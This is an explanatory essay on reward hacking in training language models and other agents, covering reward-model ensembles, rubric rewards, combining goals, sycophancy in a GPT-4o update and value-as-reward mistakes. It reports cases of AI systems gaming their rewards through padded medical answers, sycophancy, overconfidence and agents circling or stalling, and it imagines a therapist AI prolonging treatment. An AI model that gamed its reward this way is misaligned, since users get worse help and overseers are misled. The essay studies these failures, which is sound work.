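The plain output gets 0.7 in every case because the models agree about it. At β = 1 the pessimistic formula puts the suspect output slightly ahead, at 0.705, but below a β of about 0.96 the plain output scores higher. At β = 0.05 the variance rule gives the suspect output −0.80, although no model scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no set of weights on the ten scores could justify such a number.

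They nevertheless recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But a variance calculated from five models is also a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 71%. They also use the same β to set the strength of the KL penalty and the degree of pessimism, and acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

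### Errors that every model shares

All these rules use only the models' scores, so they can only respond to errors that show up as differences between scores. Suppose the ensemble has J models whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the average error is 1/J² times the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

Var = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

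With ten independent models, the variance falls to a tenth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.55σ², the same as with 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 independent models. At that correlation, a hundred models are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.

In the example of choosing the best of 100 dinners, true value and a single model's error both had variance 1. With one model, the winning dinner is overrated by 1.77 on average. Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces this to 0.24, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 1.11. The winning dinner's true value averages 1.77 with one model, 2.39 with ten independent models and 2.01 with ten correlated models, so even the correlated ensemble is an improvement.

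Correlations in practice can be about this high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and found them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

One might hope to detect shared errors by looking at how much the judges disagree. But Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that disagreement measures a different part of the error. If the judges have no constant offsets from one another, the expected variance of their scores for an output is

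σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

The disagreement among the judges and the variance of their average error always add up to σ², the variance of each judge's error. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.5, the two are 0.45σ² and 0.55σ². At a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.09σ² and 0.91σ². So if individual accuracy is held fixed, judges that agree more have a less reliable average.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores can recover the shared error. Each judge's score is the true quality q plus that judge's error e_j, ignoring a constant offset for each judge. If we add to q any function h of the outputs that averages zero, and subtract h from every e_j, the true quality and the shared error change, but every score stays the same, and so does every measure of disagreement.

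For example, suppose five reward models all give a garnished risotto 8. It may be worth 8, or it may be worth only 3 because the rice is undercooked, with all five models adding 5 points for parsley. The scores are the same either way, so to tell the cases apart, someone has to taste the rice or Ana has to make some assumption about how the models go wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty can't help, since five scores of 8 have a minimum of 8 and a variance of 0.

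The same holds for a policy trained on the average. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the models in an ensemble share a bias, adding more of them makes the policy converge to the one that is best for the biased mean reward.

Measuring shared error is also difficult because researchers rarely know the true quality of an answer and often use a stronger judge's score instead. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the stronger judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Two reference judges with independent errors would solve the problem, but such judges are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab tried on open-ended prompts ranked answers in partly opposite orders (correlation −0.21).

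In one audit, two small language models each wrote 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts, and reward models picked the best answer. A panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low because the audit measured quality with a reward model from a fourth family, which has errors of its own. Compared with a single reward model, the panel reduced the average overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The chosen answers improved less, with their shortfall from the best available answer decreasing from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first language model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

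Another audit used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the researchers could check the answers directly. With five judges and 32 candidates per problem, selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 of 120 problems. Selecting by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each, and using the best single judge gave 9. None of the six rules tested was clearly better or worse than the mean. The test was weak because the language model produced correct answers only about 3% of the time, but the results don't support the idea that a clever aggregation rule can make up for shared errors.

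### What happened when researchers trained on ensembles

The first experiments with language models were more encouraging. In 2023, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "true" reward and had it label comparisons. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five differed only in their random seeds, which determined the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

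The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. The ensembles' final true reward was about 30% higher than the single models' when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. True reward did not fall as N grew when the models' scores were combined by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty. It did fall when the scores were averaged and the labels were noisy, so the two pessimistic methods had a clear advantage here.

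In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules on their own only reduced the decline in true reward, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it and ended with a noticeably lower true reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about averaging, using human comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models made from different pretrained models gave their highest scores to different answers, out of 16, more than half the time. Reward models made from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same answers.

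This suggests that an ensemble should combine different pretrained models, and the results support this. The researchers chose summaries by best-of-N and used a larger reward model to compare them with the original policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that did not. Among the aggregation rules, the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum was generally worse, although pessimistic rules did slightly better with some smaller models.

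Even the more diverse ensembles led to reward hacking. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the original text, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

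The different evaluations probably explain part of the contrast with Coste and colleagues, whose "true" reward was itself a model. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they judged their policies with a language model that had not seen the reward models' training data. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble probably shares some of its mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a reward averaged over four models from different companies, drawn from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each model was asked whether an answer to a maths problem was correct, and the reward increased with the probability they assigned to "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write in ways that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

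A small amount of outside information worked better. In runs with a single evaluator, the researchers included the correct answers to some of the training problems in the evaluator's instructions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. This fits the proof by Afrin and Shihab, because the correct answers supplied information about shared errors that scores from any number of evaluators could not.

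### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

If reward models make the same errors on unfamiliar outputs, a designer can try to measure unfamiliarity directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. The network therefore predicts well for similar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones. They subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

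They tested this with best-of-N, using up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
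| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduces the damage from searching more widely. But the last column shows that choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model works nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the two harder tests. In these experiments, much of the benefit seems to have come from selecting typical answers rather than from correcting the reward. The penalty moved one wrong answer from first out of 1,000 to 996th, but Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the answer did not follow the required format. A correct answer in an unusual format might have fallen just as far.

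A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. This matters particularly in group-based reinforcement learning, where the policy writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scored 8, but a long, repetitive one scored 20 and raised the average to 9, so training discouraged the good answer and strongly encouraged the repetitive one. The paper's reward model outputs a range for each score, and training gives less weight to answers with a wide range. The paper reports less reward hacking than with the standard method on three preference datasets.

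Weighting each answer by how reliable its reward is may work better than applying a single penalty to the whole policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two methods in a toy problem where two actions had misleadingly high rewards. Even at the best of 20 strengths, the single penalty only partly reduced hacking and was too cautious. Weighting each action gave the highest true reward.

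It is less clear how designers should estimate the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods and found that the best one varied from case to case. It evaluated only the estimates, not what happens when a policy trains on them.

Another approach builds pessimism into the reward model before policy training. The method in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) repeatedly selects the outputs that the current reward model scores highest, then adjusts the model to be more pessimistic. In principle, a policy could then maximise the reward without a KL penalty, but this would depend on whether the earlier search had found the errors that the policy would otherwise exploit.

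### What pessimism costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. It has seen neither before, and some hypothesis gives each a very low value.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) shows how large this loss can be. An agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the goal gave 10 points and three traps each gave 4 points per visit. Singha divided the estimated value of each action by a number that grew with the disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated human annotators. With this discounting, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274, or 93.6%, and the average reward fell from 166 to 1.23.

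Singha explains that the low reward is intentional, because the agent gives up the points from the traps. This accounts for most of the drop. But 274 visits at 4 points each come to about 11 points per episode, which is more than the agent's average, so it probably rarely reached the goal. An agent that stood still would also have avoided the traps. The method also assumes that rewards are more misleading where uncertainty is greater, and this assumption fails when all the estimates share an error.

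Whether pessimism helps depends on how far the designer can trust the probabilities. In the earlier example, eight of ten models score the suspect output 1 and two score it 0. If its true value is either 1 or 0, choosing the plain output instead loses 0.1 on average when 80% of such suspect outputs are worth 1, but gains 0.1 when only 60% are. The lower figure is quite possible even if 80% was right for ordinary outputs, because a wide search tends to select outputs that the models overrate.

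If Ana can check a sample of the outputs that win the search, she can tell which case she is in. If 60% turn out to be good, she can give the robot a reward of 0.6 for such outputs. This reward is still an expectation, but it uses better probabilities and needs no extra pessimism. If she can't check, pessimism amounts to a guess that unfamiliar outputs are worse than they look. That guess is sensible when one bad dinner could poison the guests. When the worst outcome is a bland soup, it can make the robot pass up good unfamiliar dishes to avoid a minor harm.

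## What goes wrong when different goals or different people's values are added into one score?

Ana wants dinner to taste good, look good and not make anyone ill. If the robot's reward is the sum of three scores, a high score on one goal can make up for failing at another. This can happen even if all three scores are exactly right, so better measurement doesn't solve it. Wang and colleagues see this as a general cause of reward hacking. Combining many human values into one number gives the same reward to outputs of very different quality, and training then moves towards the ones that are easiest to produce.

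### How a surplus on one goal pays for failure on another

Suppose each score runs from 0 to 10. The last four columns show different ways of combining them.

| Dinner | Taste | Looks | Safety | Sum | Minimum | All at least 5? | Taste + looks, if safety is at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercooked chicken with a lavish garnish | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 | 3 | no | not allowed |
| Roast chicken | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 4 | no | 12 |
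| Boiled potatoes | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 5 | yes | 10 |

The sum selects the undercooked chicken. Compared with the roast chicken it loses 5 points for safety, but the garnish earns 6 for looks.

If Ana gives safety a weight of 1.5, the totals become 22.5, 24 and 23.5, so the roast chicken wins. But an undercooked dinner that scored 10 for both taste and looks would total 24.5 and win again, because a weight only sets how much of one goal makes up for a loss in another. That is fine for goals Ana really would trade, such as taste and cost, but no improvement in looks makes up for food poisoning.

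Ranking the dishes by their lowest score selects the potatoes. A 4 for looks then counts as much as a 4 for safety, and the robot has no reason to improve anything except the lowest score. A threshold of 5 on every goal also selects the potatoes. But if the reward is only pass or fail, the roast chicken gets no more reward than the undercooked one, so the robot can't learn that the roast chicken is closer to what Ana wants.

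With the constraint, the robot picks the roast chicken, which is probably what Ana would choose. To use the constraint, she has to decide which goal can't be traded for gains on the others and where to set its limit. The safety score may also be an estimate, in which case a robot that searches thousands of dinners for taste and looks will tend to find ones whose safety the model overrates just enough for them to pass.

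### Bounding each score before adding

Another option is to limit how much any one score can contribute. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that the output beats the reference. It rises quickly around the reference and then levels off below 1.

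If we apply this to Ana's table with a reference of 5 on each goal, the undercooked chicken gets 0.95 + 0.99 + 0.12 = 2.07, the roast chicken 2.17 and the potatoes 1.98. The roast chicken wins because most of the points for garnish no longer count. Even if looks could score up to 20, the extra 10 points would add less than 0.01.

A variant takes the logarithm of this probability before adding. The logarithm has an upper limit but no lower limit, so a serious failure on one goal still lowers the total a lot. The totals are −2.18, −1.41 and −1.40, which puts the potatoes just ahead of the roast chicken. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a dinner needs to do reasonably well on every goal to score well.

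Fu and colleagues compared such transformations on a single reward model, not on a sum of goals. They trained a 2-billion-parameter language model and had another model compare its answers with those of the starting model. Adjusted for length, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with the raw reward, 47.6% with the logarithmic version and 70.8% with the bounded reward. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave 0%, probably because the limits rose along with the average. The bounded reward helped less when training used group-based reinforcement learning.

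Bounding limits what each score can contribute, but many small contributions can still outweigh one important failure.

### Rubrics with many criteria

A *rubric* is the list of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade an answer. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts, each 0 or 1, so the scores are already bounded.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how this kind of reward affects medical advice. The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters, then measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge scored the answers on both measures.

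| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

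Training on the sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When the user said only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

A summed score rewards meeting an easy criterion as much as meeting a hard one of equal weight. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance, and the model can already write the reminder. The researchers saw this incentive before training by editing the model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

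Grouping criteria, so that the model earns points only by meeting all of them, changes how much each one affects the expected reward. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time. If these are independent, the chance of earning the group's points is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1. A small increase in the chance of meeting the hard criterion is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the same increase for an easy one by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so improving on the hard criterion raises the expected reward nine times as much.

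This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but every trained version in the table remained well below the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. Putting all the criteria into a single group prevents this, but in about two thirds of the batches every answer then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The effect of training also varied by subject. With the summed reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers could not fully explain.

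Grouping also relies on the judge to detect when part of a group is missing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that judges often miss this. They trained models with a weak or a strong judge and checked the verdicts with three stronger judges. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In 36% of the wrong verdicts, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things.

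Other methods keep the sum but change what goes into it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, which makes answers harder to tailor to a fixed checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales each criterion's scores within a group of answers before adding them, because scores on some criteria barely differ between answers. Rescaling could reduce the imbalance that Fan and colleagues found between equally weighted criteria, but a high score on one criterion could still offset failure on another.

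### Goals that the score leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that rewards rose while answers got worse, but they mainly blame what the rubrics leave out. After the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using a rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but the same judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

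About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. This evidence is correlational, but the explanation is consistent with the grouping experiments, where changing only how the criteria were combined recovered well under half of the loss.

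*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens to goals left out of a score. In its model, people care about L features of the world and always want more of each, but the robot's score depends on only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every feature.

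Suppose Ana's robot has 12 hours a week for cooking, cleaning and helping Ben with homework, and each task is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The score includes only cooking and cleaning.

| Hours on cooking, cleaning and homework | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

True value rises at first, because the robot was spending too little time on cooking and cleaning. But as long as any time is left for homework, the robot can raise its score by moving some of it to cooking or cleaning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, whatever weights the score gives to the features it includes.

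The loss from hitting the minimum can be limited, as in the example, where homework can't go below zero hours. The main theorem gives the conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. The omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and moving far in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact for every u.) Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition. If the omitted feature were the household's savings and the robot could borrow without limit, it would keep taking on more debt for ever smaller improvements to dinner.

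Leaving homework out gives it a weight of zero, which few parents would endorse. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that homework matters as much as each of the other two goals and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Maximising the expectation then gives homework half the weight of each other goal, so the robot spends about 1.3 hours on it. If homework does matter, the week is worth 5.77 instead of 4.90. Averaging over beliefs can therefore keep a goal from being ignored, provided at least one hypothesis includes it.

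Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. If the robot holds every omitted feature constant, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain, but this is hard when there are many such features and nobody has written them down. Alternatively, people can keep updating the score to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only while the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state in their model, under some further assumptions.

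### When annotators differ for reasons the model cannot see

Designers choose the weights when they add goals together, but when a reward model learns from many people's comparisons, the fitting procedure sets the weights implicitly. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is.

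Suppose ten guests compare three dishes. The values come from an example in the paper.

| Dish | Value to the guests | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 for six guests, 0 for four | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Pasta | 3 for nine guests, 1 for one | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Soup | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The guest who gives pasta a 1 is one of the four who dislike curry. Curry beats both pasta and soup by six votes to four, and pasta beats soup by nine to one. A dish's *Borda count* is its average share of the vote against every dish, including itself, where its share is set at 0.5. Curry's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57.

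The paper proves that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the standard reward model ranks options by their Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives pasta a score about 0.15 above curry. The robot therefore cooks pasta, although curry beats it head to head and is worth more than twice as much on average. Pasta scores higher because nearly everyone slightly prefers it to soup, and the votes don't record how strong each preference is.

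Without the soup, curry would come first, so the other dishes in the data can change the winner. Guests can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If two curry lovers falsely say they prefer soup to pasta, pasta's Borda count drops to 0.53 and curry wins.

A better way of fitting comparisons can't solve this in general. Suppose fish is worth 3 points more than the usual dinner to Ana and 1 point less to Ben, so it is better on average. If it were worth 1 point more to Ana and 3 points less to Ben, it would be worse on average. Ana and Ben would vote the same way in both cases, so no method that uses only their votes can distinguish the two cases.

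The Borda ranking matches average value in some cases, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Underweighting strong preferences can also be an advantage, since it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating. But it can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well-off and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying. The chatbot learns to leave it out, although some students badly need it.

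As an alternative, the paper trains reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so collecting more of the same data doesn't necessarily reduce it. The paper tests this on comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward models which standard applied. It uses a language model to relabel half the data, because otherwise the reward models could often guess the standard from the prompt.

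They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, on prompts designed to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. One that output probabilities over ten values did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its average, but 13.4% when they used a value near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would persist under optimisation.

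This kind of caution can also lower the average value to the guests. If the robot ranked the three dishes by the lowest value any guest gave each one, it would cook the soup, which has the lowest average value.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

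OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and that their relative weights shape the result. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

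OpenAI's longer explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, which it calls an early assessment, lists changes to how the model used memory and newer data, as well as the thumbs-up ratings that are often blamed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that each may have contributed when they were combined. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more emphasis on having focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer explanation gives no weights and reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the ratings remains unclear.

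A weighted sum could easily produce this pattern. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.4, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so testing each new signal separately would not reveal the problem.

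The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It has since committed to letting behaviour problems block a release even when other measures look good. This is a constraint like Ana's limit on safety, but it applies to the release decision instead of the model's reward.

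### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Subtracting points for a bias like sycophancy or long-windedness can redirect optimisation towards another bias, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170. But the confidence the model expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

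This may have happened because caveats make answers longer. Suppose the reward model gives 9 points to a careful answer of 200 tokens and 6 points to a blunt, overconfident one of 100 tokens. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the careful answer scores 1 and the blunt one scores 2, so the combined score rewards overconfidence even though the penalty depends only on length.

Length may be linked to sycophancy in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although they found no significant change in sycophancy in their training experiment.

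Designers can easily miss such a shift because they usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy towards different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get identical results on a fixed test set whether it succeeds, creates a new bias or goes too far. This holds even if the testers know the true value of every answer in the set. The cases in their proof differ only in the reference policy, which determines which answers the trained policy will favour.

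They recommend measuring the quality of the answers that a policy produces after optimising the corrected reward, along with at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. The recommended test would catch the overconfidence in their experiment, but it can only detect shifts in features that someone has thought to measure.

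## What goes wrong when estimated future value is paid at every step?

A full fridge on Monday is valuable because of the dinners it will provide. If Ana's robot receives that value as reward on Monday, and again on Tuesday because the fridge is still full, it has been rewarded twice for dinners that nobody has eaten. This can happen even when the value estimates are exactly right. A value function already sums the rewards expected over future steps, so adding up its values at every step counts the same dinners repeatedly.

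### Counting the same dinner several times

Suppose the fridge holds ingredients for five dinners, nothing spoils, and each dinner is worth 10 when Ana and Ben eat it. With n dinners left, the value of the fridge is 10n. Suppose the robot receives this value as reward every evening, just before it decides whether to cook.

The dinners are worth only 50, but if it cooks every evening, it collects 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 150, because Monday's dinner counts once and Friday's counts five times. If it never cooks, it collects 50 every evening, or 250 by Friday, and it can continue indefinitely while Ana and Ben get no dinner.

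In general, the reward at step i is part of the value of every step up to and including i. Without discounting, the sum of the values is therefore

V(s₁) + V(s₂) + V(s₃) + … = 1 × r₁ + 2 × r₂ + 3 × r₃ + …

so a good outcome is worth more to the agent the longer it puts it off.

In a well-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal, and as Marklund and colleagues retell it, the agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances and never arrived. Circling yields a net reward only if the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding back. Similarly, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes,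 Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024).

### How little confusion it takes

A learned reward can easily include some estimated future value by mistake, even though few designers would use a value function as the whole reward. Marklund and colleagues show that a small amount may be enough to produce the worst possible policy.

Their example has three states, which we can turn into a party at Ana's house. Most days the robot is waiting for a date that suits all the guests. If it looks for one, it has a small probability ε each day of finding one and starting to prepare. It loses 1 point for each day it spends preparing. It can then move on to the party, which earns it M points and lasts one day, after which it goes back to waiting. The robot can stay in the waiting or preparing state indefinitely.

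Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A robot that always moves on spends about 98% of its days waiting and just under 1% each on preparing and on the party. Its average reward per day is

r* = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.19 / 1.02 ≈ 0.186

The worst average it can get is −1, by preparing forever.

The value of a state is the total future reward in excess of this average. If we set the value of waiting to 0, the party has a value of 20 − 0.186 ≈ 19.81, and preparing has a value of −1 − 0.186 + 19.81 ≈ 18.63, since the party is only a day away. Now suppose the robot learns a proxy reward that is 90% true reward and 10% value.

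| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Party | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

A robot that prepares forever averages 0.96 on the proxy, while one that holds parties averages only 0.21 because it spends nearly all its time waiting. Training on the proxy therefore leads to endless preparation and a true average of −1, even though the proxy scores the party itself far above preparing.

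With these numbers, the policy changes once value makes up about 6% of the proxy. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it falls as parties become more valuable and rarer. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum share of value, however small, the best policy under the proxy is actually the worst one if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

This failure requires a highly rewarding state that the agent can't visit often, and a promising but unrewarding state that it can stay in or keep returning to. The paper suggests that therapy could have both. An AI therapist might earn reward whenever a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by assigning one-minute exercises forever.

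### Why human choices mix up means and ends

Suppose Ana watches two short clips in which a robot takes a chicken out of the fridge. In the first, it puts the chicken on the counter, and in the second, it puts it in the bin. Nobody eats anything in either clip, but Ana picks the first because she expects dinner to follow. The standard method of reward learning assumes her choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips, so it learns to reward a chicken on the counter even if no dinner follows.

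More formally, Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The probability of each choice then follows the logistic formula, with this total as the score. The standard method uses the same formula but has no separate term for V. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, r(s₀) cancels, leaving only the difference in V. The paper proves that the learned reward then equals V plus a constant, given unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states. In the party example, a robot with this reward would prepare forever whenever the party was worth more than about 1.01.

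Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, because more of the consequences happen before the clip ends. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of only a second or two, so much of what people cared about could easily have come later.

Marklund and colleagues see this effect in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It kept receiving the learned reward for being on the ladder, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

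One remedy is to use the bootstrapped return when fitting the choices. Van Roy explains in *Reward Learning* (2025) that both r and V can be learned from the same choice data. But if r and V are separate functions and every comparison covers one step from a shared start, the choices contain no direct information about r. The designer therefore also needs longer or more varied clips. Marklund and colleagues doubt that perfect separation is possible, and the party example suggests that near-perfect separation might not be enough.

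### Process rewards and the repeated step

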